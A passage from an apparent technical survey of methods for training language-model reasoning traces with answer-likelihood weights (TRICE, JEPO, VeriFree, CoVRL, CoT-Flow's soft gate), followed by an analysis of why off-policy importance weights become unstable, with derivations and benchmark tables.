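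This is a loss of signal as well as a variance problem. Averaging over more updates would reduce the noise, but the estimate would converge to zero instead of the true trace term. The bias is therefore as large as the term itself, and the model would never learn which traces to prefer. The noise in each update also still grows with the length of the trace.

The answer term remains, but it too has a weight of 1 for every trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, suspect that such a fixed weight promotes poor reasoning. In their example, a trace concludes that 7 apples remain, but the reference answer is 6. The update still teaches the model to write "6" after that trace, and so to disconnect its answers from its reasoning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, also warn that a raw single-sample estimate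 may reinforce low-quality paths, and they use a soft quality gate to prevent this.

### Self-normalised weights

The obvious repair is to sample $K$ traces and divide each answer likelihood by the group's mean:

$$\hat w_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\ell_j}.$$

Statisticians call these weights *self-normalised*. They add up to $K$, and $K=1$ gives the cancellation above. A milder form of the same error remains for any larger finite $K$, because each trace contributes to its own denominator. A good trace raises the mean and so gets too little weight, while a poor one lowers it and gets too much.

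The example with equal numbers of 80% and 20% traces illustrates the size of this bias. Suppose one logit sets the chance of a good trace, so that the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for a good trace and −0.5 for a poor one. The true trace term is $0.5\times1.6\times0.5-0.5\times0.4\times0.5=0.3$. The self-normalised estimate averages 0 with one trace, 0.15 with two, 0.236 with four and 0.272 with eight. After the first few samples, doubling the number of traces roughly halves the bias, as is usual for self-normalised estimates.

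Dividing by the mean of the *other* traces would give the right direction on average for each question, because the denominator would be independent of the trace. But the weights could become very large. If one trace makes the answer 90% likely and the other three each make it 2% likely, the first trace would get a weight of 45. Self-normalisation gives it a weight of 3.75, and the weight can never exceed 4.

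### TRICE: sampling from the posterior

A weight of 1 is correct if the traces already come from the posterior. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduced TRICE, an early method based on this fact.

TRICE keeps one trace in memory for each training question. At each step the model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one only if it leads to the right answer. The update then raises the probability of the stored trace if that trace is correct. The replacement rule is a case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that sample from a distribution through repeated random changes. In general the rule accepts a new trace with probability $\min\{1,\ell(\text{new})/\ell(\text{old})\}$, where $\ell$ is the likelihood a trace assigns to the right answer. Phan and colleagues treat the answer as a fixed function of the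 trace, so $\ell$ is either 0 or 1 and the rule reduces to accepting correct traces.

The drawback of storing traces is that they can become stale. If the model answers a question correctly one time in fifty, a stored trace lasts fifty visits on average, and the model's posterior may have changed by then. The resulting bias shrinks as accuracy rises or the learning rate falls.

TRICE also subtracts a *control variate*, a quantity that averages zero but is correlated with the noise in the gradient estimate. It is $\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde z\mid x)$, where $\tilde z$ is the newly written trace and $\beta$ is the acceptance rate on the other questions in the batch. If the new trace is correct, its update is multiplied by $1-\beta$. If it is wrong, the update raises the probability of the stored trace and lowers that of the new one. At 95% accuracy, a correct trace has about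 a twentieth of its former effect, and the rare failures provide most of the signal. Phan and colleagues show that when $\beta$ equals the accuracy, the variance is proportional to one minus the accuracy, so it falls to zero as accuracy on the training set approaches 100%.

The TRICE experiments used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and tuned only a set of vectors at the start of the prompt. On 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE reached 72.8% with the control variate and 67.8% without. STaR, an earlier method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces, reached 62.0%. STaR never found a working trace for about 8% of the training questions, against about 1% for TRICE. On the GSM8K word problems, however, TRICE scored 74.7%, below the 77.9% for plain rejection sampling, which generates several traces per question and trains on the correct ones.

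### JEPO: bounds from several traces

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, avoid estimating $1/P$ by maximising a quantity slightly below $\log P$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\log\ell(z)]\le\log\mathbb{E}_z[\ell(z)]=\log P .$$

Samples can estimate the gradient of the left-hand side without bias. This gradient has the same two terms as before, but the reward in the trace term is now $\log\ell(z)$ and the weight on the answer term is fixed at 1. The one-sample bound therefore distinguishes good traces from bad ones, unlike the one-sample estimate of the weight. However, the bound can be loose when answer likelihoods vary a lot.

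Averaging $n$ traces *inside* the logarithm tightens it:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)\Big].$$

The bound rises with $n$ and approaches $\log P$. In its gradient, the answer term has exactly the self-normalised weights. For the trace term, Tang and colleagues subtract a baseline computed from the other traces, which gives trace $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_j\ell_j\Big)-\log\Big(\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\ell_j\Big),$$

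the amount by which including the trace raises the log of the group's mean. In a large group this is close to $(w_i-1)/n$, so the update approaches the exact one, with a baseline of 1 subtracted from the answer-likelihood weight.

Tang and colleagues call the method JEPO and tested it on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the MATH dataset, the multi-sample bound gave clearly higher training reward than the one-sample bound for the same drift from the starting model. Both used four traces per update, so the gain came from the formula rather than extra sampling. Increasing $n$ from 1 to 8 helped further. On test questions, the multi-sample version roughly matched reinforcement learning with a program that recognises equivalent expressions. At 70 billion parameters it was slightly ahead, with about 70% accuracy.

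JEPO is more useful where no program can check the answers. In a set of about 22,000 harder problems, the checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers. JEPO did slightly better there than ordinary reinforcement learning when a language model judged the answers the checker rejected. It also gave long reference proofs a higher probability than supervised fine-tuning did, but nobody assessed the proofs the model itself wrote.

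For short answers, JEPO worked best when Tang and colleagues cut the answer term to a hundredth of its strength or less. They suspect that the full-strength term teaches the model to memorise answers after poor traces. For proofs, full strength worked better, probably because the trace is only an outline and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

### Sampling with the answer in the prompt

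On a hard question, all $K$ traces may be poor, and no reweighting can produce a good one. The sampler can instead get the answer as a hint. The weight then needs a second factor, because the hint changes which traces appear. With $q(z\mid x,a)$ for the hinted sampler, it is

$$\rho(z)=\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,a)}\times\ell(z).$$

The left factor is an off-policy ratio between the model without the hint and the sampler with the hint, and the right factor is the answer likelihood.

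Phan and colleagues tried weights of this kind before settling on TRICE, but ran into two problems. The off-policy ratio is a product over tokens and is usually smaller for longer traces, so training favoured ever shorter traces until some were empty. Careful tuning kept traces from becoming empty, but the hinted sampler learned to reason just as it would without the hint and then add the right answer at the end.

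Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. They replace the product of token ratios with its geometric mean. If a thousand tokens each have a ratio of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004 and the geometric mean is 0.99. This adds bias but removes most of the variance. To discourage the hinted sampler from leaking the answer into the trace, they train it to imitate the *unhinted* model's traces, weighted by self-normalised answer likelihoods. They then train the final model on the hinted sampler's traces, weighted by self-normalised values of $\rho$.

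When an answer has many correct forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6, one can estimate $\ell$ by computing the probability of a single reference form and scaling it up, or by sampling several answers after the trace and counting the correct ones. Counting has the lower worst-case variance once $\ell$ exceeds one over the number of correct forms, and it did slightly better on mathematics.

The method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Fine-tuning on the dataset's original traces gave 51.4%. Without the hint, the method scored 48.2%, so the hinted traces clearly matter. The main runs provide less evidence about the weights, because they used them more to select traces than to weight them. For each question, they kept only the hinted trace with the highest weight, alongside the original trace.

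In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) introduce CoVRL, which shows the model the answer for a random half of the training examples and hides it for the rest. The trained policy averages the model's token probabilities with and without the answer. An off-policy ratio corrects for the difference between this mixture and the distribution that sampled the token. If a token has probability 0.6 with the answer and 0.2 without, the mixture gives it 0.4, so its ratio is 0.67 when the answer was in the prompt and 2 when it was not. The ratio cannot fall below a half. Separately, the log-likelihood of the answer serves as the reward, and the answer term applies only to traces with above-average reward.

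CoVRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on nine benchmarks from 37.8% to 50.2% after training only on non-mathematical questions. Sampling half the traces without hints worked better than sampling 10% or 90% without them. The method depends heavily on a penalty that keeps the mixture close to the unhinted model. When Wen and colleagues reduced the penalty's coefficient to 0.1, the average fell to 27.4%, well below that of the untrained model.

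### The answer's probability as the reward

Another way to avoid estimating $1/P$ is to drop it. Maximising $P$ instead of $\log P$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta P=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(z)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\ell(z)\big)\big],$$

which even a single trace estimates without bias. The cost is that each question's gradient shrinks in proportion to $P$, which favours easy questions. VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses this gradient and subtracts the mean of the other traces' answer likelihoods in the trace term.

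If only one string counts as correct, $P$ is also the expected reward under an answer-checker, so VeriFree has the same objective as ordinary training with 0/1 rewards, but without the noise from sampling the answer. After a trace that gives the answer a likelihood of 0.3, a checker returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of 0.21, while VeriFree always uses 0.3. Zhou and colleagues prove that using the likelihood never increases the variance of the gradient, and Tang and colleagues prove the same with leave-one-out baselines included.

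Applied to the four traces from earlier, the rules give these advantages in the trace term:

| Answer likelihood | VeriFree | JEPO, one-sample bound | JEPO, four-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 2.21 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | −0.51 | −2.86 | −0.28 |
| 0.08 | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The overall scale matters little because JEPO rescales its advantages, but the proportions matter. VeriFree and the four-sample bound penalise the two bad traces about equally. The one-sample bound penalises the 2% trace almost three times as heavily as the 8% one, because a logarithm magnifies differences between small numbers.

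Zhou and colleagues trained models with VeriFree on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 59.8% to 67.2%, while a version trained with a separate verifier model reached 65.9%. VeriFree scored half a point higher than the verifier version at 4 billion parameters and a tenth of a point lower at 1.7 billion. The verifier's reward also included penalties for format and length, so the effect of lower variance can't be isolated from these small gaps. Removing the baseline from VeriFree lowered the smallest model's score by more than three points.

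In a longer answer, one unexpected word can bring the probability of the whole string close to zero. *RLPR* (2025) instead proposes using the average of the answer's token probabilities as the reward. It also drops questions whose rewards vary too little between traces.

Averaging the token probabilities has the opposite weakness, because the average responds too little to a single important token. Take a ten-token answer in which nine easy tokens have probability 0.95 and the important one has 0.05. A trace that raises the important token to 0.9 raises the average only from 0.86 to 0.945, while the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.03 to 0.57. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Reasoning Models* that an averaged reward can therefore favour trivial traces. In their experiments with Llama models, the traces from RLPR, which uses such a reward, quickly became short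 and repetitive.

Alternatives to a plain average include the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which one very improbable token pulls down sharply, and weighted sums that emphasise tokens the model finds hard to predict without a trace. The method also subtracts the score of an empty trace and sets negative results to zero, so only traces that improve on no reasoning get a positive score. After training on 200,000 question-answer pairs, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.2% on nine benchmarks with the best weighted sum and 54.9% with the geometric mean, compared with 46.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs. On Mistral-7B the geometric mean scored highest, so the evidence for emphasising hard tokens is weaker than the evidence for avoiding a plain average.

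Wen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both retrained the earlier methods under common conditions. The JEPO figures are for the one-sample bound.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, CoVRL's nine benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, Native Reasoning's nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 46.0 |
| JEPO, one-sample bound | 46.5 | 49.0 |
| VeriFree | 47.1 | 48.1 |
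| RLPR | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| CoVRL | 50.2 | – |
| Native Reasoning, best version | – | 56.2 |

Each team's own method came first in its own comparison, which is a reason for some caution. The order of JEPO and VeriFree changes between the columns, so neither a logarithmic nor a plain probability reward is clearly better. Neither comparison includes JEPO's multi-sample bound, the version that Tang and colleagues found better. The gains are also less certain for small models. On Llama-3.2-3B, all three earlier methods scored between 34.1% and 35.7%, below supervised fine-tuning at 36.4%, while the best Native Reasoning version reached 39.9%.

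The two teams found different effects from changing the form of the reward. Wen and colleagues tried four forms within CoVRL, based on probabilities or log-probabilities, and the average score stayed between 49.7% and 50.6%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the choice moved the average score by as much as 9.4 points, on Mistral-7B. Answer length may explain the difference. The whole-string probability, the geometric mean and the average are close together when the answer is a number or a short phrase, but they can rank the same traces quite differently when it is a paragraph.

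## What does a soft quality gate do in place of that weight?

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced CoT-Flow, which replaces the answer-likelihood weight with a soft quality gate. The gate is zero for a trace that makes the reference answer less likely than is typical for its group, and it rises gradually above that point. The gate is much easier to compute than the exact weight, but the update no longer follows the gradient of $\log P$.

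### The gain from each token

Let $P_i$ be the probability that the model eventually gives the reference answer after writing the first $i$ tokens of a trace. Before the first token this is $P_0=P$, the average answer likelihood, and after the last of the $T$ tokens it is $P_T=\ell(z)$. CoT-Flow scores each token by its gain in log-probability:

$$v_i=\log P_i-\log P_{i-1}.$$

A token that raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 has a gain of $\log 2\approx0.69$. A token that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1 has a gain of −1.39, and a filler token has a gain near zero.

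Over a whole trace the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the gains add up to $\log\ell(z)-\log P$. All traces for a question share the same $\log P$, so it drops out when the trainer compares traces within a group. Each trace is left with a single score, $\log\ell(z)$, even though Liu and colleagues call the reward dense, meaning that it scores every step. The same score is the reward in JEPO's one-sample bound.

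CoT-Flow also uses the gains to choose tokens during decoding, without any training. This decoding method produced its best-known result, raising Qwen3-4B from 40.8% to 56.7% on AIME 2024. Because the gate operates only in training, that result isn't evidence for the gate.

### Two terms in the gradient

The reward $R(z)$ depends on the model's weights, because the model itself computes the answer likelihood. The product rule therefore splits the gradient in two:

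$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[R(z)]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta R(z)\big].$$

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient. CoT-Flow computes it as GRPO does, with a group-relative advantage based on $\log\ell(z)$, so the term lowers the probability of below-average traces.

The second term depends on what the trainer differentiates. If it differentiated both probabilities in every gain, the intermediate ones would cancel again and leave $\nabla\log\ell(z)-\nabla\log P$. CoT-Flow treats the earlier probability in each gain as a constant, so that the model cannot earn a larger gain by making its own starting point worse. Nothing then cancels, and the second term becomes

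$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log P_i\Big].$$

Each term in this sum makes the answer more likely from one point in the trace onwards. That is a sensible aim, but the sum exists only because the earlier probabilities are held constant. It is not part of the true gradient of the expected gain.

Write $s_k$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $k$. The derivation used earlier for $\log P$ then gives, for each prefix,

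$$\nabla_\theta\log P_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\ell(z)}{P_i}\Big(\sum_{k=i+1}^{T}s_k+\nabla_\theta\log\ell(z)\Big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways of finishing the trace from that point. The factor $\ell(z)/P_i$ is an answer-likelihood weight for a single prefix.

These weights show where a trace went wrong. Suppose a trace makes a fatal mistake at token 300 and ends with an answer likelihood of 0.02. If the answer's probability was 0.5 until then, the weight is 0.04 for prefixes that end before the mistake and about 1 for those that end after it. Estimating the weights properly would take far too much compute, because it requires sampling several completions from every prefix of every trace. Estimating $P_i$ from the one completed trace avoids this sampling but makes every weight 1, the cancellation described earlier. Liu and colleagues replace all $T$ weights with one gate,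 $M(z)$, computed from the finished trace.

### Why later tokens get more weight

Because the gate is the same for every prefix, it moves outside the sum, and what remains is a matter of counting. Token $k$ appears once for each prefix that ends before it, and there are $k-1$ of those. The answer term appears once for each of the $T$ prefixes. Dividing everything by $T$, to keep the second term on a scale similar to the first, gives

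$$M(z)\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{k-1}{T}\,s_k+\nabla_\theta\log\ell(z)\Big].$$

In a trace of 1,000 tokens, the first token has a weight of 0, the hundredth about 0.1, the middle one 0.5 and the last almost 1. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a reward for later tokens, which they say affect the final answer more directly. The derivation doesn't support that reading, since $k-1$ only counts prefixes. A choice of method in the first line can settle the outcome and still get almost no credit from this term. Closing words that don't affect the answer add nothing on average but add noise, which the weighting makes largest at the end of the trace. The first term still gives all tokens equal credit.

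### Which traces pass the gate

For a group of $G$ traces, the gate is

$$M(z)=\max\big(0,\ \log\ell(z)-\mu\big),\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\log\ell(z_j).$$

The four traces from before have answer likelihoods of 0.9, 0.6, 0.02 and 0.08. Their logarithms average −1.76, so the gates are about 1.66, 1.25, 0 and 0. The good traces get most of the update, as they would under the exact weight. The answer term is also zero for the other two, so this part of the update doesn't teach the model to write the right answer after a trace that points to a different one.

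The average of logarithms is the logarithm of the *geometric* mean, which is very sensitive to tiny values. Here the geometric mean is 0.17, while the ordinary mean is 0.4. If we replace the two poor traces with one at 0.1 and one at one in a million, the ordinary mean is still 0.4, but $\mu$ falls to −4.18. The trace at 0.1 now passes with a gate of 1.88, more than the 0.9 trace got in the first group, though 0.1 is only a quarter of the ordinary mean. One tiny value is enough to make the gate reinforce a trace that leaves a 90% chance of some other answer.

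A median of the logarithms would have blocked that trace. Ranks also limit the influence of one terrible trace. NOVER, a method described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ranks the traces in a group by how well they predict the reference answer and bases the reward on the rank.

Longer answers also tend to produce larger gates, because a log-likelihood is a sum over the answer's tokens and the differences between traces tend to grow with length. The formula does not correct for this.

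### What the gated term estimates

If we hold $\mu$ fixed and ignore the weighting by position, the part of the term that acts on the trace is an ordinary policy gradient with the gate as its reward. It raises the expected value of $\max(0,\log\ell(z)-\mu)$, which is the amount by which $\log\ell(z)$ exceeds the group's average, or zero if it doesn't, rather than raising $\log P$.

The difference changes how much each question counts. In the earlier example, where half the traces make the answer 80% likely and half make it 20% likely, the exact trace term is 0.3 and the gated term, in a large group, is 0.17. If the poor traces make the answer only 0.2% likely, the exact term rises to 0.50 and the gated term to 0.75. The exact weight of a good trace in this example cannot exceed 2, whereas the gate keeps growing as the bad traces get worse.

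The cut-off can even make the gate favour the worse method. Suppose a steady method always makes the answer 50% likely, while a gamble makes it 90% likely half the time and 5% likely otherwise. The gamble averages 47.5%, so the gradient of $\log P$ favours the steady method. But if the model uses the two equally often, the average gate is 0.43 for the steady method and 0.51 for the gamble, because the gate is zero for any trace below the mean, however far below. The gate alone would therefore be a risky training signal. CoT-Flow's first term corrects the problem in this example because it penalises the gamble's failures in full and is much larger than the second term.

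Liu and colleagues justify the gate as a way to reduce variance, and it does. In the example with 80% and 20% traces, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 1.67 times its mean with the exact weight and equal to its mean with the gate. But subtracting a baseline of 1 from the exact weight gives an estimate of 0.3 for either kind of trace, with no variance and no bias. The example favors the baseline because it has one parameter and a known $P$, but it still shows that discarding the poor traces loses information that a baseline would use.

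### Four gates compared

Liu and colleagues tested the gate against three alternatives by training Qwen3-1.7B with each and following its accuracy on AIME 2024. The *binary* gate is 1 for above-average traces and 0 for the rest. The *ratio* gate divides the answer likelihood by an average, and the *absolute* gate is the answer likelihood itself. On the four example traces they give:

| Answer likelihood | Soft | Binary | Ratio to arithmetic mean | Ratio to geometric mean | Absolute |
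|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.66 | 1 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The soft gate trained most reliably. The binary gate improved at first but levelled off early. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gate treating slightly better traces the same as much better ones. The absolute gate failed to converge, and the ratio gate was unstable.

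The evidence is thin. Training was entirely on-policy and used 5,000 problems sampled at random from DeepMath's roughly 103,000, with eight responses per problem and 16 problems per batch. Liu and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars for the comparison, and each AIME 2024 question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Chance variation in a single run probably doesn't explain a total failure to train, but it could explain the gap between the soft and binary gates.

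The soft gate is also stronger on average than the binary gate (0.73 versus 0.5 in the table), so switching gates changes the size of the second term relative to the first. All four runs included the second term, so we can't tell from this comparison whether including it helps.

### Why was the ratio gate unstable?

The ratio gate is the closest of the four to the theory, so its failure is the most surprising result. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the ratio's "exponential nature", which they say caused numerical overflow and exploding gradients. Whether that is possible depends on how the average in the denominator, $\bar p$, is defined, and they do not define it.

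Dividing by the arithmetic mean prevents such an explosion, because it gives the self-normalised weights, which cannot exceed the group size, eight here. Dividing by the geometric mean sets no such limit. If one trace in eight makes the answer 90% likely and the other seven make it one-in-a-million likely, the geometric mean is about $5.5\times10^{-6}$ and the ratio for the first trace is about 160,000. The soft gate for that trace is the logarithm of the ratio, about 12. The reference to an exponential suggests that the software used the geometric version, computing $\exp(\log\ell(z)-\mu)$ with the $\mu$ from the soft gate. If this inference is right, the experiment never tested the weight recommended on theoretical grounds.

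Another possible cause is that the two gates that failed, the ratio and the absolute gate, subtract no baseline. When all the traces for a question do equally well, every ratio is close to 1, and when the question is easy, every absolute gate is too. Both then bring back the noisy one-sample estimate. The soft gate is close to zero in such a group. The binary gate still passes some of the traces at full strength, however small their advantage, which may be why it levelled off.

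Bounded ratios do work in other methods. Tang and colleagues applied them to answer likelihoods in JEPO's multi-sample bound. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to 0/1 rewards. Its method, MaxRL, gives each response the advantage $(r_i-\bar r)/\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the arithmetic mean of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 with one success, the success gets +15 and each failure gets −1, so failed traces are penalized rather than ignored.

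MaxRL also comes with an exact account of its bias. If a question has success rate $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $1/p$ times the gradient of $p$. With $N$ responses, MaxRL's expected update has the factor

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{N-1}}{p}$$

instead. With 16 responses this is 7.9 at a success rate of one in ten, where the exact factor is 10. At one in a hundred it is 14, against 100. The bound that keeps the weights stable therefore costs most on the hardest questions. *SERA* (2026) tackles this by giving more of the sampling budget to questions with low success rates.

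The MaxRL experiments trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. When a perfect checker could pick out the correct response, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. These experiments don't directly test the ratio gate, because with 0/1 rewards the ratio never involves likelihoods as small as one in a million. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the formula to graded rewards and proves that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. With the answer likelihood as the reward, that formula is the arithmetic ratio gate with a baseline of 1, the obvious variant that Liu and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

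### Training without a gate

One can leave out the noisy sum of token gradients in the second term instead of gating it. This leaves the policy gradient on $\log\ell(z)$ plus an ungated answer term, which is JEPO's one-sample bound. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested this update on two models with 3 billion parameters, using the average score of the other traces as the baseline. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over two seeds, with 32 traces per question. "Most likely" means the model always picks its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random.

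| Model and dataset | 0/1 reward, most likely | Log-likelihood, most likely | 0/1 reward, sampled | Log-likelihood, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 |

Training was stable without any gate. The model's most likely answers were about as accurate as under 0/1 rewards, or better, but sampled answers were much worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a log-likelihood reward punishes confident mistakes heavily, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. They found no strong difference between this update and JEPO's multi-sample version when the model gave its most likely answer.

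Liu and colleagues found that CoT-Flow reached higher accuracy than GRPO on AIME 2024 and 2025 with shorter traces, and they credit the dense reward, which they say penalises redundant steps. Yet in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, the plain log-likelihood reward also shortened traces early in training. The length later recovered on mathematics with short answers but never on long proofs, where Llama's traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, leaving little more than supervised fine-tuning. The decline probably began because shorter traces tended to come with a higher log-likelihood at the start of training. CoT-Flow's first term uses the same reward, so the gate may play no part in shortening its traces.

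Other quality gates from 2026 act on the reward instead of the gradient. *TEMPO* (2026), a method for testing forecasts on past events without letting the model use later knowledge, multiplies each response's reward by three bounded factors. They measure how much of the response's listed evidence its reasoning cites, how far the number of evidence items varies, and whether the reasoning is long enough. The length factor reduces the reward only below a minimum length. A bounded factor can't grow without limit, as a ratio to a geometric mean can. Because the factors change the reward before responses are compared within their group, a poor response can fall below the average and become less probable, whereas CoT-Flow's gate can only withhold reinforcement.

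## Why do importance weights for off-policy trajectories become unstable?

The off-policy ratio corrects for differences between the sampler and the trainer, unlike the answer-likelihood weight and its gates. For a whole trajectory, it is the product of thousands of token ratios. Differences of a few per cent per token can multiply into weights that are close to zero for most trajectories and very large for a few, and those few determine the update. Correcting each token separately avoids the long product but leaves a bias.

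### Why sampler and trainer differ

Developers accept part of the difference between the sampler and the trainer in order to train faster. Generating a batch takes as long as its longest response, and adding hardware does not shorten that response. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers therefore often sample a large batch, split it into mini-batches, and update the model on each one in turn. If 8,192 responses are split into eight mini-batches of 1,024, the trainer is seven updates ahead of the sampler when it reaches the last mini-batch.

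Asynchronous training removes the waiting altogether, because the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the sampler loads new weights mid-response, so one trajectory can contain text from several versions of the model. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds each batch from whichever trajectories finish next, so the versions also differ between trajectories.

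Engine mismatch has humbler causes. Computers round after each operation, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits. Sampling software adds numbers in a different order from training software and often stores them at lower precision. Zheng and colleagues point out that the sampling software can even give different outputs for the same input. They split each token's ratio into the two sources:

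$$\rho_t=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{policy lag}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the sampling and training software compute from the same old weights.

Mixture-of-experts models make both factors worse. In these models, a router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through the few with the highest scores. When two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can change which expert is chosen, and the token's probability jumps. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.9 under the sampler and 0.001 under the trainer. The paper defines the ratio as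 trainer over sampler, so this token's ratio is about 0.001, not near 900 as the paper states. A ratio of 900 requires a probability of 0.001 under the sampler and 0.9 under the trainer, and the sampler would draw such a token only once in a thousand times. Even so, that token would add $0.001\times900^2=810$ to the average squared ratio at its position, an average that is about 1 when the two models agree.

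*Routing replay* reduces the problem by making the trainer reuse recorded expert choices. One version reuses the choices that the training software makes with the old weights, which removes routing changes caused by lag. Another reuses the sampler's choices, which also removes changes caused by engine mismatch. Both versions introduce a bias, because the updated model would otherwise send some tokens to other experts. Zheng and colleagues tested them on a model with 30 billion parameters. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early without replay, so some bias was worth accepting even at a small lag. The first version did better with two updates per batch and the second with four or eight, probably because the second changes the expert choices even for the first update on each batch, and its benefit outweighs this extra bias only when the lag is larger.

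### Errors in the recorded probabilities

Some apparent differences between sampler and trainer come from faulty records. Suppose the sampler generates "unlikely" as two tokens, "un" and "likely", but passes only the text to the trainer. The trainer tokenizes the text again and may get a single token, "unlikely". It then computes the probability of a token sequence that the sampler never generated, and later tokens may no longer line up with their recorded probabilities. Passing the original token IDs to the trainer prevents this.

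The recorded probabilities can also describe the wrong distribution. Many samplers adjust the model's probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. If the sampler records the probabilities from before this step, a trainer with the same model at temperature 1 will compute a ratio of 1 for both tokens. The true ratios are 0.85 and 3.4.

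Top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens and rescales the rest, causes a similar error. Suppose the remaining tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step. The sampler then draws each of them with a probability about 1% higher than the unadjusted probability on record. Because these errors all have the same sign, they compound, inflating the trajectory ratio by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 tokens. Recomputing the sampler's probabilities in the training software doesn't help, because engine mismatch may change them. Hu and colleagues therefore store the probability with which the sampler actually drew each token.

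### How the ratio grows with length

Even perfect records leave the problem of length. The trajectory ratio is

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \log w=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho_t .$$

Assume that the log-ratios $\log\rho_t$ are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each token ratio must average 1 over the sampler's choices, because the trainer's probabilities sum to 1. For a Gaussian with mean $m$, the average of $\rho_t$ is $e^{m+\sigma^2/2}$, so $m=-\sigma^2/2$. The average of $\rho_t^2$ is then $e^{2m+2\sigma^2}=e^{\sigma^2}$, and multiplying over $T$ independent tokens gives

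$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{\sigma^2T}.$$

With $\sigma=0.02$, 95% of token ratios lie between about 0.96 and 1.04. The weight has second moment $e^{0.0004\,T}$ and variance $e^{0.0004\,T}-1$.

| Tokens | Average squared weight | Median weight | Share of trajectories that carry half the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 55 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| 32,000 | 360,000 | 0.0017 | 0.017% |

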